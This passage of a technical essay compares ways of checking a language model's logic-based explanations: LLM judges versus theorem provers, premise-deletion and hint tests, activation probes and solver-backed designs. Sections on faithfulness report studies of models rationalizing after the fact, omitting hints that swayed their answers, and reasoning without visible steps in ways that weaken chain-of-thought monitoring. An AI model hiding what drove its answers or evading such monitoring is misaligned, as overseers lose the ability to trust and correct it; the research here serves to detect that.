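Suppose a judge receives all six premises, followed by this request:

> Is the following step correct? "Lan passed the lab exam (4), and so passes the course (1)."

This can lead the judge to pass the step wrongly. The judge is given premise 5, that Lan submitted the report, and can work out that Lan passes the course. "Yes" is then a reasonable answer, because the prompt doesn't make clear whether the question is about the claim's truth or its support.

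A prompt limited to the cited premises removes the ambiguity:

> Assume these two statements are true. Whoever passes the lab exam and submits the report passes the course. Lan passed the lab exam. Must it be true that Lan passes the course? Use no other information about Lan or the university. If not, describe a situation in which both statements are true and Lan does not pass the course.

This prompt doesn't establish that Lan submitted the report, so a competent judge should answer no and describe a case in which Lan never submitted it. This description is the solver's countermodel in words, and a reader can check it against the two statements in a few seconds, which is much easier than checking a bare "no".

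The checker can also run the solver's other tests. If a step fails, the checker can repeat the question with all six premises. If a step passes, the checker can test it for over-citation by removing one cited premise at a time.

### How direct judging compares with a solver

LogicGraph, the benchmark of questions with many proofs, allows a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues generated its questions with a program that works backwards from a conclusion. The program picks one of seven basic argument forms and creates the premises that the form requires. To prove Q by modus ponens, for example, it creates P and "if P then Q". It expands the new premises in the same way until the proof is deep enough, then returns to an intermediate conclusion and builds another proof of it. To prevent accidental extra proofs, the program gives each new premise a fresh symbol unless it deliberately reuses an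 old one.

A language model then turns the symbols into a story, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks the result. Each of the 900 finished questions has 2 to 19 minimal sufficient sets, and the average depth is about six steps.

To check a system's proofs, a language model separates them, works out what phrases like "from the previous step" refer to, and translates each step into formulas. Prover9 then tests whether each step follows from the support it cites and whether the premises used in the proof entail the conclusion. Wu and colleagues compared this method with language models that judged the proofs directly and were given the reference proofs. The table shows how often each agreed with labels supplied by four of the researchers.

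| Checker | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with extended reasoning, as judge | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The same model was therefore far more reliable at translating than at judging. But conditions were nearly ideal for translation, because the stories were written from formulas and the translator received examples that matched the two. Real regulations don't come with matching formulas, so the solver's advantage would probably be smaller there.

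The judges accepted some invalid steps and rejected some valid ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, judging directly, rejected a valid step that Prover9 accepted. The step was a compressed proof by cases, which concluded that there is no infection because A or B holds and each rules out an infection. Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026), in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, saw a similar tendency when a model judged two versions of the same reasoning. The summarized version scored 87.3% for validity and the detailed one 94.3%. They attribute the difference to the judge treating omitted steps as gaps.

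In the opposite case, the model QwQ-32B derived "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing Rule 5, the only rule that connects them. Prover9 rejected the step, but the judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges fill such gaps from context or prior knowledge. Lan's faulty step has a similar gap, but it is missing a fact rather than a rule.

Models often leave gaps like these. The share of proposed proofs that were valid ranged from 8.5% for GLM-4.6 to 90.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Wu and colleagues chart the types of error without stating exact rates, but they name invalid deductions and insufficient premises as the most prominent. In one example, a model cited only two premises, that a research team does its fieldwork in spring or summer and that it completes its study if it does the fieldwork in summer. The model concluded that the team completes the study,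 but it didn't address the case where the fieldwork happens in spring. Other premises on the list cover that case, so the conclusion is true and a judge with the full list could easily miss the gap.

### Relevance, coherence and necessity

A step can follow from its support and still not belong in the explanation. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) distinguish relevance and coherence from correctness. A step is relevant if it addresses a necessary part of the question, and coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it. They recruited six experts in mathematics education, and three of them labelled every step of each of 200 solutions, half of which had at least one incorrect step.

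They then tested whether a judge does better when it can't see the later steps, since seeing how a solution ends may lead it to accept an early flaw. Hiding them raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels for correctness on competition problems from 82.1% to 92.2%. Agreement barely changed for relevance (87.0% to 87.3%) and fell slightly for coherence (83.8% to 83.6%).

Those last figures are also inflated, because most steps are relevant and coherent, so a judge that always says yes will usually be right. On a version of F1 that gives good and bad steps equal weight, GPT-4o scored only 0.71 for relevance and 0.70 for coherence.

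Checking that steps are relevant and coherent does not replace checking that they are valid. Do and colleagues looked at the school-level solutions that contained an incorrect step. Of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent, 52% still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. They take this as a sign that the two properties help, which may be right, but the comparison covers only about 50 solutions. In some of these solutions, experts found every step relevant and coherent even though at least one was incorrect.

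Models that judge steps are even worse at spotting unnecessary ones. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) inserted more than 20,000 needless steps into correct solutions to school mathematics problems. These were exact duplicates, paraphrases, irrelevant truths, circular remarks, and single steps broken into tiny pieces. A good check for necessity should flag the inserted steps and keep the originals. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large model trained to score reasoning steps, kept 84% of the exact duplicates. ReasonEval 34B, which scores redundancy separately, kept 78% of the duplicates but only 3% of the irrelevant truths.

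A model that scores validity is right to accept a duplicate step, because a true statement is still true when repeated, but its score does not show whether the step is needed. Lee and Yu propose a different measure, which combines a step's similarity to its neighbour and to the question, its information per word, and how much it changes the meaning of the text so far. This measure removed every duplicate, but it also flagged about half of the original steps. Lee and Yu argue that nearly all of those could be merged into shorter ones. Merging them may save computation, but a student may need to see the original steps.

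For logic-based explanations, the removal test is a better guide because it directly checks whether the conclusion still follows without a given premise. It also catches unnecessary premises that a similarity measure would miss because they are closely related to the question and repeat nothing. An example is premise 3 in an explanation that mixes Lan's two proofs.

### What human raters add

People can rate things that no entailment test measures, such as whether a student would understand the explanation, which the professors judged in the final of the XAI Challenge. They can also recognise when a regulation is ambiguous. They are less reliable at judging strict validity. In P-FOLIO, for example, one annotator turned "not both" into "neither", and a second reader accepted the mistake.

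Raters should therefore answer separate questions about validity, necessity and clarity. A rating form could reasonably start from the error types of Golovneva and colleagues, which include missing steps, repetition and redundant information. When rating validity, raters should see only the cited premises, as the judge does. A rater who has just read that Lan submitted the report can overlook that this premise wasn't cited as easily as a model can.

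### When a judge is enough, and how to calibrate it

A judge is good enough for choosing which explanations a person should read first, and for comparing versions of a system during development, as long as its error rates stay the same. It is also the natural choice for steps that depend on ordinary meaning, such as whether Subway counts as a restaurant. VERICOT similarly uses one to decide whether a common-sense premise is acceptable. When a single wrong pass does real harm, as in a decision to refuse someone a degree, a judge is not enough, and the check needs either a solver with formulas that someone has checked or a careful person.

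Steps that a solver has already checked can show how far to trust the judge. The test set can start with valid steps whose formulas are reliable, for example from ProofWriter or from a set of regulations translated by hand. Removing one premise from each step gives an under-cited copy, and the solver can confirm that the claim no longer follows. The set also needs valid compressed steps, which judges tend to reject, and real mistakes from the system under test, because planted ones are too easy. GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in school-level solutions with planted errors, but only 65% in solutions that a model had got wrong by itself.

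The result should be two numbers: a, the share of valid steps that the judge accepts, and b, the share of invalid steps that it accepts. If the judge accepts a share q of new steps, and p is the true share of valid ones, then

q = a·p + b·(1 − p), and so p = (q − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a is 95% and b is 30%, and the judge accepts 885 of 1,000 new steps. The formula gives p = (0.885 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.90, so about 900 of the steps are valid. About 30 of the 885 accepted steps are invalid, and about 45 of the 115 rejected steps are valid. Since nearly 40% of the rejections are wrong, someone should review them before they count against the system. If a and b are almost equal, as when GPT-3.5-turbo judged whole solutions, the formula is useless because the verdicts contain almost no information.

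Asking the same judge several times is a poor substitute for calibration, because a majority vote corrects random errors but not errors the judge makes every time. When Ling and colleagues took a majority of ten votes per step instead of a single vote, the share of correct solutions accepted rose from 86% to 92%, but the share of faulty solutions caught rose only from 38% to 40%.

The two rates apply only to the task, model and prompt that produced them. For instance, Langner and colleagues found 95% agreement between a person and a model that judged final answers, but they used a different model to judge the steps, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable the step judgements are. Calibrating on solver-checked steps has a similar limitation, because those steps translate well into logic and a judge is most useful for steps that don't. A calibration set should therefore include some steps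 that translate poorly, labelled independently by two people who saw only the cited premises.

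## Testing whether the explanation reflects the inference the model used

A solver, or even a perfectly calibrated judge, would accept a valid explanation that a model wrote after reaching its answer in some other way, because both examine only the text. To find out whether Lan's two-step explanation describes the inference behind the "Yes", a tester has to change something and watch how the model behaves, or look inside the model.

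A language model writes an explanation word by word, like any other text, and can imitate the many well-constructed arguments in its training data. It has no record of its inference to copy from. Steps written after the answer cannot have helped produce it. If the steps come first, they may have helped, but the model can also derive the answer directly from the premises, which are still in its input.

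Newer models also have less need to write out their steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, including the need to reason in writing. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

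OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without written steps to pretraining, since models that predict text better also reason better this way. Lan's question would take a student less than a minute, so a strong model can answer it without writing anything. The model may still use the steps it writes, but we can't assume that it does.

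### Editing a premise and asking again

Suppose a model answers that Lan may graduate and cites premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 as its reasons. Changing one of those premises should then affect the answer, while changing premise 6 should not. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines faithful reasoning similarly. A tester alters the factors the model cited as decisive, then checks whether its new answer fits what the reasoning implied.

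A first test is to replace premise 5 with "Lan did not submit the report". Premises 1 and 3 then no longer apply to Lan, and no premise rules out graduating without a report, so the answer should change from Yes to Uncertain (or to No under a closed-world assumption). Negating the premise is a better test than deleting it because, if it were only deleted, a model might assume that a student who passed the lab exam also submitted the report.

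If the model still answers Yes, premise 5 probably had no influence, and the explanation shouldn't have cited it. If the model answers Uncertain, premise 5 matters, but both proofs use it, so the result doesn't show which proof the model followed. If the model answers No, the premise also matters, but the model has mistakenly treated one way to graduate as the only way.

Deleting premise 2 is less informative. The answer should stay Yes, because premise 3 still leads to graduation. A model that used premise 2 the first time can use premise 3 on the rerun, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that premise 2 was unused. Questions like this, with several minimal sufficient sets of premises, are overdetermined.

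Suppose one system can find only the proof through premises 1 and 2, a second can find only the proof through premise 3, and a third finds whichever proof is available.

| Edit | Only through 1 and 2 | Only through 3 | Either proof (always correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate 5 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Delete 2 | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Delete 3 | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Delete 2 and 3 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
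| Delete 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deleting premise 2 or 3 shows which proof a system used only if the system then gives a wrong answer. A system that is better at finding proofs is more likely to find another one and still answer correctly, so the test is less useful for identifying the proof it originally used.

Edits to uncited premises can be more revealing. If the explanation cites premises 1, 2, 4 and 5, but deleting premise 3 changes the answer from Yes to Uncertain, the system evidently relied on premise 3. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the explanation reflects the original inference, because a system that had used premise 3 might have found the other proof after the deletion.

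### Models that give up a conclusion too easily

Real models complicate this further because they often change a correct answer without good reason. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a question, withdrew one supporting premise, and asked again. In half the cases, the remaining premises still supported the original answer, as premise 3 does for Lan. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

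| | FOLIO | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 63.1% | 52.7% |
| After, when the answer should stay the same | 30.9% | 28.6% |
| The same, with brief written reasoning | 53.5% | 41.2% |
| After, when the answer should change | 81.3% | 42.3% |

On FOLIO, the models did far better when the answer should change than when it should stay the same. They would show this pattern if they tended to drop a conclusion whenever its support was removed. Park and colleagues saw the pattern even in a trivial task, where a candidate should win by having priority or, if nobody has priority, by having the highest score. One candidate had both. After losing priority, that candidate should still have won on score, but the models chose it only 46.7% of the time.

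If a model answers Uncertain after premise 2 is withdrawn, it may have relied on that premise, or it may have reacted to the withdrawal itself. Asking models to review the remaining evidence hardly helped. Among the five models given this instruction, accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same fell by 0.8 points on FOLIO and rose by 2.2 points on ProofWriter.

In this experiment, the original premises and the model's first answer stayed in the conversation. A tester can avoid some of the resulting problems by giving the model the edited list of premises as a new question, without mentioning that a premise was withdrawn. The test also needs a control. *DeltaLogic* (2026), which builds edited questions from FOLIO and ProofWriter, includes edits that add an irrelevant fact and should not change the answer. If a model changes its answer in 30% of questions when the tester removes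 a cited premise, but in 10% when the tester adds an irrelevant one, only about 20 percentage points can reflect dependence on the cited premise.

### Questions with only one minimal set

Testing on questions with only one minimal sufficient set of premises avoids overdetermination. Every proof then uses every premise in that set, so deleting any of them should change the answer.

A solver can find such questions without listing all the minimal sets. It removes each premise from the full list in turn and tests whether the rest still entail the answer. If they don't, the removed premise is necessary, meaning it belongs to every minimal set. If the necessary premises alone entail the answer, they form the only minimal set. For Lan, only premises 4 and 5 are necessary, and they don't entail graduation, so there is more than one minimal set. Without premise 3 in the list, premises 1, 2, 4 and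 5 are all necessary and together entail graduation, so they form the only minimal set.

Suitable questions are common. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) used a solver to count the minimal sets in several collections, and found that 93% of the problems in FOLIO, as corrected by Brunello and colleagues, have exactly one. In a sample of 1,800 ProofWriter questions, only 0.6% had several minimal sets and no step common to all proofs. That count excludes questions like Lan's, where one of the proofs takes a single step. Still, the shortest proof of a depth-5 ProofWriter question averages 5.05 steps, of which 4.74 occur in every proof.

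Testing a model by deleting premises takes more care with ProverQA. The premises in its stored reasoning always entail the conclusion, but a smaller set is enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. A tester who deletes a premise because the stored reasoning cites it may therefore expect the answer to change when it should stay the same.

If we delete premise 3 and the model then depends on premise 2, we learn that it can use premise 2 when premise 3 is missing, but not that it did so while premise 3 was available. Results from single-set questions are evidence about how a system generally behaves. Applying them to Lan's original question requires assuming that the system behaves the same way when more than one set of premises supports the answer.

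The alternative is to keep the original question and edit all the supports together. Deleting both premises 2 and 3 blocks both proofs, so the answer should become Uncertain. If the model still answers Yes, it was probably guessing or relying on something outside the list, such as an expectation that hard-working students graduate. If the answer changes, the model depends on at least one of the two premises, but the test can't determine which one or whether it depends on both.

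A tester could also change the premises so that each leads to a different correct answer. Suppose premise 2 allows Lan to graduate in June, premise 3 allows it in July, and the question asks for one month in which Lan may graduate. Either month is correct, but the model's choice suggests which premise it used. If it nearly always answers "July", yet cites the course in premise 2 to explain its answer to the version without months, there is some reason to doubt that explanation.

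Even a single minimal set of premises doesn't determine the order of the steps. Juran and colleagues give an example with one fact and a chain of five if-then rules. If a reasoner may join neighbouring rules before applying them, there are 42 minimal proofs. All 42 use the same six premises, so editing the premises gives the same results for each proof.

### Predicting the answer to an edited question

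Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, test whether a model's reasoning helps a second language model, the simulator, predict the first model's answers. The simulator sees a question with the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts its answer to an edited version of the question. A prediction made without the reasoning serves as a baseline. Reasoning that improves the predictions contains some true information about how the first model behaves, while reasoning that makes them worse is misleading.

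The question about Minh, who passed the course through transferred credits, would be a suitable edit. But a simulator that is good at logic can work out the right answer without the explanation and predict that a competent model will give it. Hase and Potts therefore limit their general edits to questions on which the simulator and the tested model disagree about the correct answer.

They also trained models to write reasoning that makes such predictions easier. The tests included SNLI, a collection of everyday sentence pairs labelled for entailment. Training improved detection of planted cues by 35 points, but predictions for general edits by only 2. It seems much easier to teach a model to mention one known influence than to describe its reasoning well enough for a reader to predict new cases.

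### Corrupting a step or cutting it off

Another kind of test changes the written reasoning and keeps the question the same, whereas premise edits change the question. According to Nwadike and colleagues, if a model depends on its intermediate steps, changing one that matters should have a predictable effect on the answer.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this on PrOntoQA. They took correct reasoning, changed one step (for example, from "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus"), cut off everything after it, and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. Let m be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one, scaled so that models are comparable. The effect of the corruption is

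100 × (m before − m after) / |m before|.

A value of 100 means the correct answer has lost its whole lead, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means the lead has grown. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each task had 100 problems.

| Model | Correct answers | Average effect | Most influential step, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% | 84.3 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 20.6 | 16 |
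| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | −52.5 | 11 |

All three models look equally good judged by their answers, but they depend on the written steps to very different degrees. Ye and colleagues take Gemma's negative value as a sign that it rationalizes after the fact. They may be right, but a model that ignored its steps completely would score close to 0, so Gemma's steps did influence the answer, though not in the way their content would suggest.

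Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the most influential step after the first. They report that it usually lies 70–85% of the way through the reasoning, and that later steps have little effect or even a harmful one. On PrOntoQA, this pattern fits only Gemma. For the other two models, the horizon is the last step, so no steps follow it. The pattern is clearer in school mathematics, where the horizon is step 5 or 6 of 8, and in a bracket-matching task, where it is step 9 to 11 of 12.

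Cutting off the later steps also makes the results harder to interpret, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. If corrupting step 12 has little effect, the model may not use step 12, or the first 11 steps may already have been enough.

Editing an explanation to test whether the model's answer depends on it can also rate a worse reasoner as more faithful. Suppose a tester changes step 1 of Lan's explanation to "Lan does not pass the course", removes step 2, and asks for the answer. A model that answers Yes may be ignoring its written steps, but it may also have detected that the new step 1 contradicts premises 1, 4 and 5 and corrected it. The test would rate a model that answers No as more faithful, although that model followed the altered step to a wrong answer.

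Cutting off steps instead of corrupting them is simpler but has a similar weakness. If the model still answers Yes with the whole explanation removed, the explanation was not necessary for that answer. But on a question this easy, a strong model would still answer Yes whether or not it normally uses the steps it writes.

### Sufficiency and necessity as information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a measure that works without a specially designed edit. They write P for the prompt (the question and premises), C for the written reasoning and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that decides the answer flows from P through C to A. In a shortcut, it flows from P straight to A. They define three properties:

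- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Sufficiency and necessity here describe how a text relates to a model's behaviour, whereas in the solver tests they describe how premises relate to a conclusion, so an explanation can pass one pair of tests and fail the other.

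The first two properties are weak tests of explanations like Lan's. The text ends with "so Lan may graduate", so a reader can predict the answer from it, and looking back at the premises adds nothing. Both properties therefore hold almost automatically, even if the model invented the explanation after reaching its answer. Only necessity can distinguish such an explanation from one the model used to reach its answer.

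Jia and colleagues measure necessity in two ways. The first blocks the model's access to the reasoning and records how much the answer's probabilities shift. The second uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word's internal representation, and computes the reasoning's share of that sensitivity. Both usually require the model's weights, though a tester can sometimes approximate the first from outputs alone.

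They tested the measures on two models answering graduate-level science questions with hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged its influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, in line with these rates, but the necessity measure that blocks access ranked the models in the opposite order. A measure that ranked two models at random would get the order right half the time, so the entropy and gradient measures still need testing on more models, and on logic problems.

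### Hints that the explanation should mention

A hint test introduces an influence the tester knows about. The tester adds a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is No", keeps the cases where the model's answer changes to match, and checks whether the explanation mentions the remark.

The result closest to rule-based questions comes from Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%.

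In the Lan example, if a hint leads the model to answer No, its explanation has to misread a premise or include an invalid step, because the premises entail Yes. A solver can catch that. But if a hint leads the model to answer Yes when it would otherwise have been wrong, the model can still write the correct two-step explanation, which will pass every check of validity and citation. The other checks therefore cannot detect the influence of helpful hints, the kind that DeepSeek-R1 rarely mentioned. To find such cases, a tester needs questions that the model gets wrong by itself and right with the hint.

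Young's own study is larger but uses general knowledge and science questions. It covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, across 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the share of responses that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did.

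Reasoning models usually write a long working text before the answer that the user sees. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts and 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. Some of the gap may come from the final answers being shorter, but a student who sees only the final answer misses the information either way. The rates also depend on the classification method. In an earlier comparison by Young, three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

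Nwadike and colleagues report the objection that hint tests confuse influence with completeness. A hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning, for example by making the model examine one option more closely, without being mentioned in the text. The reasoning would then be incomplete but not fabricated. This is a fair defence of free-form reasoning, but it works less well for citation tasks, where the system is supposed to list what the answer rests on and use nothing outside the premises.

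Even when an explanation correctly mentions that the model followed a hint, such as a professor's opinion, it can still cite premises that the model never used.

### Reading internal activations

The remaining tests examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small program for reading a particular piece of information from them.

The most ambitious tests for logic problems try to recover the proof the model used. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) introduced MechanisticProbe, which is meant to reconstruct the model's reasoning tree from its attention, the weights that control how much each word draws on earlier ones. For a ProofWriter-style question, the tree would show which facts and rules lead to each conclusion. In Lan's case, it could in principle show whether the answer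 draws on premise 2 or premise 3, which the deletion test cannot show.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) used a probe to read intermediate conclusions from the activations of models that solve logic problems without writing steps. A solver determined which statements were provable. On problems up to depth six, the maximum used in training, the probe got better at identifying provable intermediate statements as the number of layers grew. This looks like forward chaining, where a reasoner applies every rule it can and keeps the results.

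If Lan's model works that way, a probe should be able to decode "Lan passes the course" from its activations. But forward chaining derives everything that follows from the premises, whether or not the answer needs it. The model would therefore represent this conclusion even if the answer came from premise 3, so finding it with a probe doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

Ye and colleagues trained probes to read the final truth value on PrOntoQA. The probes were about 92% accurate for all three models, even Gemma, whose confidence rose when its reasoning was corrupted. A probe may also pick up something other than its intended target, such as how the task is laid out. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) takes its title from this problem.

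In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train a classifier called VERITAS to detect unfaithful reasoning directly. They translate the activations at each layer into the words those activations make the model more likely to produce. They then compare faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question, and train VERITAS on how these words change across layers and over the course of the reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3 on LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful cases, so guessing scores 50%.

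| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| VERITAS | 71.9% |
| Tracking the scores of the possible answers | 70.9% |
| Cutting the reasoning off early | 69.5% |
| Language model as judge | 60.6% |
| Probe on the last word of the reasoning | 56.1% |
| Probe on a middle word | 46.1% |

Averaged across datasets, VERITAS does much better than the judge and the ordinary probes. But on logic questions, it is only one point ahead of tracking the answer scores, and it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the cases. This accuracy is useful for comparing systems but too low for deciding whether a single explanation is faithful.

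Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Pres and colleagues describe activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. If a state copied from "Rome is the capital of" makes the model complete "Paris is the capital of" with "Italy", that part of the state carries information the answer uses. For Lan, a researcher could copy in the state that represents "passes the course" from a case where the student fails, and leave all six premises unchanged. If the answer is no longer Yes, the model was using the route through the course, even though premise 3 was available. If it stays Yes, the model may have used premise 3 from the start or switched to it after the change. The method also requires finding the right part of the state and having access to the model's weights.

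### The dispute over validity and faithfulness

These tests are indirect and often ambiguous. Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to measure both whether an explanation is valid and whether it is faithful to the inference the model used, but they argue that validity more directly supports claims about reasoning ability. Most problems have many possible solutions, and a system that reliably writes correct steps has shown that it can construct one. Programs can often check those steps. Nwadike and colleagues support continuing to use written reasoning while measuring and improving its imperfect faithfulness.

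*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, proposes overseeing models by reading their reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. A valid argument that hides the model's real motive would defeat that purpose. Jia and colleagues hold that written reasoning is useful for monitoring only when it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Young attributes a less strict view to Baker and colleagues, that reasoning can reveal a good deal about dangerous behaviour without matching the model's computation exactly.

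Much of the disagreement depends on whether the claim is about an argument or the system that wrote it. Faithfulness adds little to a single decision backed by a valid proof, such as Lan's, and matters more when people trust the system with cases that nobody checks.

This testing also matters when applying a rule takes judgement. Suppose Lan and Minh each hand in the report a day late, and the rules don't define "submitted". A model could count Lan's report as submitted but not Minh's, and give each of them an explanation that follows from how it read the facts in that case. Checking either explanation alone would find no fault. Neither explanation cites the names, so swapping them and asking again could expose the difference in treatment. Even a system whose answer comes from a solver has this problem if a language model decides what counts as submitted.

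## Systems that build the explanation from the inference

Hints and probes are attempts to recover a system's hidden inference. The alternative is to design a system that can reach an answer only through steps it records, and to present those steps as the explanation. Some of these systems make a language model derive one conclusion at a time. Others translate the premises into logic and use a solver for the deduction.

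### One conclusion at a time

ProofWriter is a model as well as a dataset, and Tafjord and colleagues built the model in two versions. One generates the answer and the whole proof in a single output, so the answer need not depend on the proof. The iterative version is trained to take some facts and rules and generate one new conclusion that can be reached with a single rule, along with the rule and facts behind it. A program adds the conclusion to the facts and runs the model again, until the model outputs "None". The program then searches the facts for the statement in the question. The answer is True if the statement is there, False if its negation is there, and, in an open world, Unknown if neither is there.

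On Lan's list, the runs might go like this:

1. Premises 1, 4 and 5 give "Lan passes the course".
2. Premise 2 and the first conclusion give "Lan may graduate".
3. Nothing new follows, so the model outputs "None".

The model could also have used premise 3 to reach the conclusion about graduation, and the record would then cite premise 3. Deleting premises from the question can't reliably distinguish these two cases, but here a tester can read the record.

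Tafjord and colleagues describe such proofs as the model's actual decisions rather than rationalizations. This is right for the chain as a whole, because the system answers True only if some step has produced "Lan may graduate". It is less certain within a step, because the model has all six premises as input while generating it and could use premise 5 but cite only 1 and 4.

Selection-Inference, a 2022 design by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, closes this gap by splitting each step into two calls to a language model. The first call selects a few premises, and the second, which receives only those premises, draws the conclusion. If the first call selects premises 1 and 4, the second has no access to Lan's report. It can still wrongly conclude that Lan passes the course, because a language model's output need not follow from the premises it is given. The citation would then be accurate but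 the step invalid, which the solver test for single steps would catch.

The 2026 system of Canoğlu and Qara has a prover check each step against its cited support, but its final answer depends less on those steps. When the language model answers True or False, the system returns that answer even if the prover rejected some of the steps. The prover determines the answer only when the model answers Uncertain. For example, when Grok 4.3 stopped too early on the question of whether Bob is green, the prover showed that he is not, and it could have done so without Grok's one step. The system therefore returned False, although the model's written reasoning supported Uncertain.

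Canoğlu and Qara also ran the prover on the 2,500 questions that the models had answered True or False. It proved the same answer for 2,412, the opposite for 13 and neither for 75. A stricter version of the system that withheld every answer the prover couldn't confirm would lose only 3.5% of these answers, and could print the prover's own proof for the rest.

### Letting a solver derive the answer

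Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Lyu et al., 2023) has a language model translate the question into a program with comments in ordinary language, then runs the program to get the answer. Only the code is a true record of how the system computed the answer, because the interpreter ignores the comments.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work on logic problems in a similar way. A language model writes the formulas, a solver suited to the type of problem derives the result, and an interpreter turns the result into an answer. The interpreter can be a fixed rule, such as mapping "entailment" to True, or another language model. If the formulas cause an error, the system returns the error message to the model, which revises them. *LINC* uses one prover, Prover9, has the model translate each problem ten times, and takes a majority vote over the results.

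Two experiments support the claim that the solver does the deduction in such systems. In *LINC*, when the smallest model, StarCoder+, wrote the formulas and then answered by itself, it did no better than always choosing the most common label. In *SatLM* (2023), removing the solver and having the model answer directly reduced accuracy to the level of ordinary prompting. So the formulas alone were of little help to these older models. The presence of formulas is also no evidence that a solver ran. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) trained a model to write out steps in the style of a solver, which look like a solver's record although no solver produced them.

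Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. Even if the translation is wrong, the answer still comes from the formulas, so a proof built from them accurately records the computation. But the formulas no longer mean what the premises mean, so the proof is about a different set of rules.

Much of the work since 2025 has been on translation. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni and colleagues have the model write a plan in words, listing the people and things in the problem, their properties, and how each sentence should become a constraint. The model then writes a program from the plan, with up to two rounds of repair. The system makes up to 20 attempts, discards those that don't lead to exactly one answer, and takes a vote among the rest. On AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from the American law school admission test, discarding those attempts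 raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%.

This filter is weaker for questions like Lan's. A law school puzzle has five options and one correct answer, so a faulty translation often leaves no option or several. When the labels are True, False and Uncertain, a faulty translation can still produce exactly one answer. For example, if the translator writes CompletesCourse in one formula and PassesCourse in another, the solver may find no proof and return Uncertain. On ProofWriter, discarding attempts made no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, though at 98.3% it had little room to improve.

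*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses the solver to locate the mistake. When the formulas contradict each other, the system extracts a minimal set of conflicting ones and prompts the model to reconcile them with the text. This set is more informative than an error message, but a system for university rules also needs a way to stop editing, because if two regulations really do conflict, a model that edits until the conflict disappears will have changed one of them.

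### Building Lan's explanation from the solver

A solver that reports only "unsatisfiable" gives an answer without an explanation. To get one, the program gives each formula a label before the run. In Z3's Python interface, the outline is:

```
s = Solver()
s.assert_and_track(premise_1, "p1")
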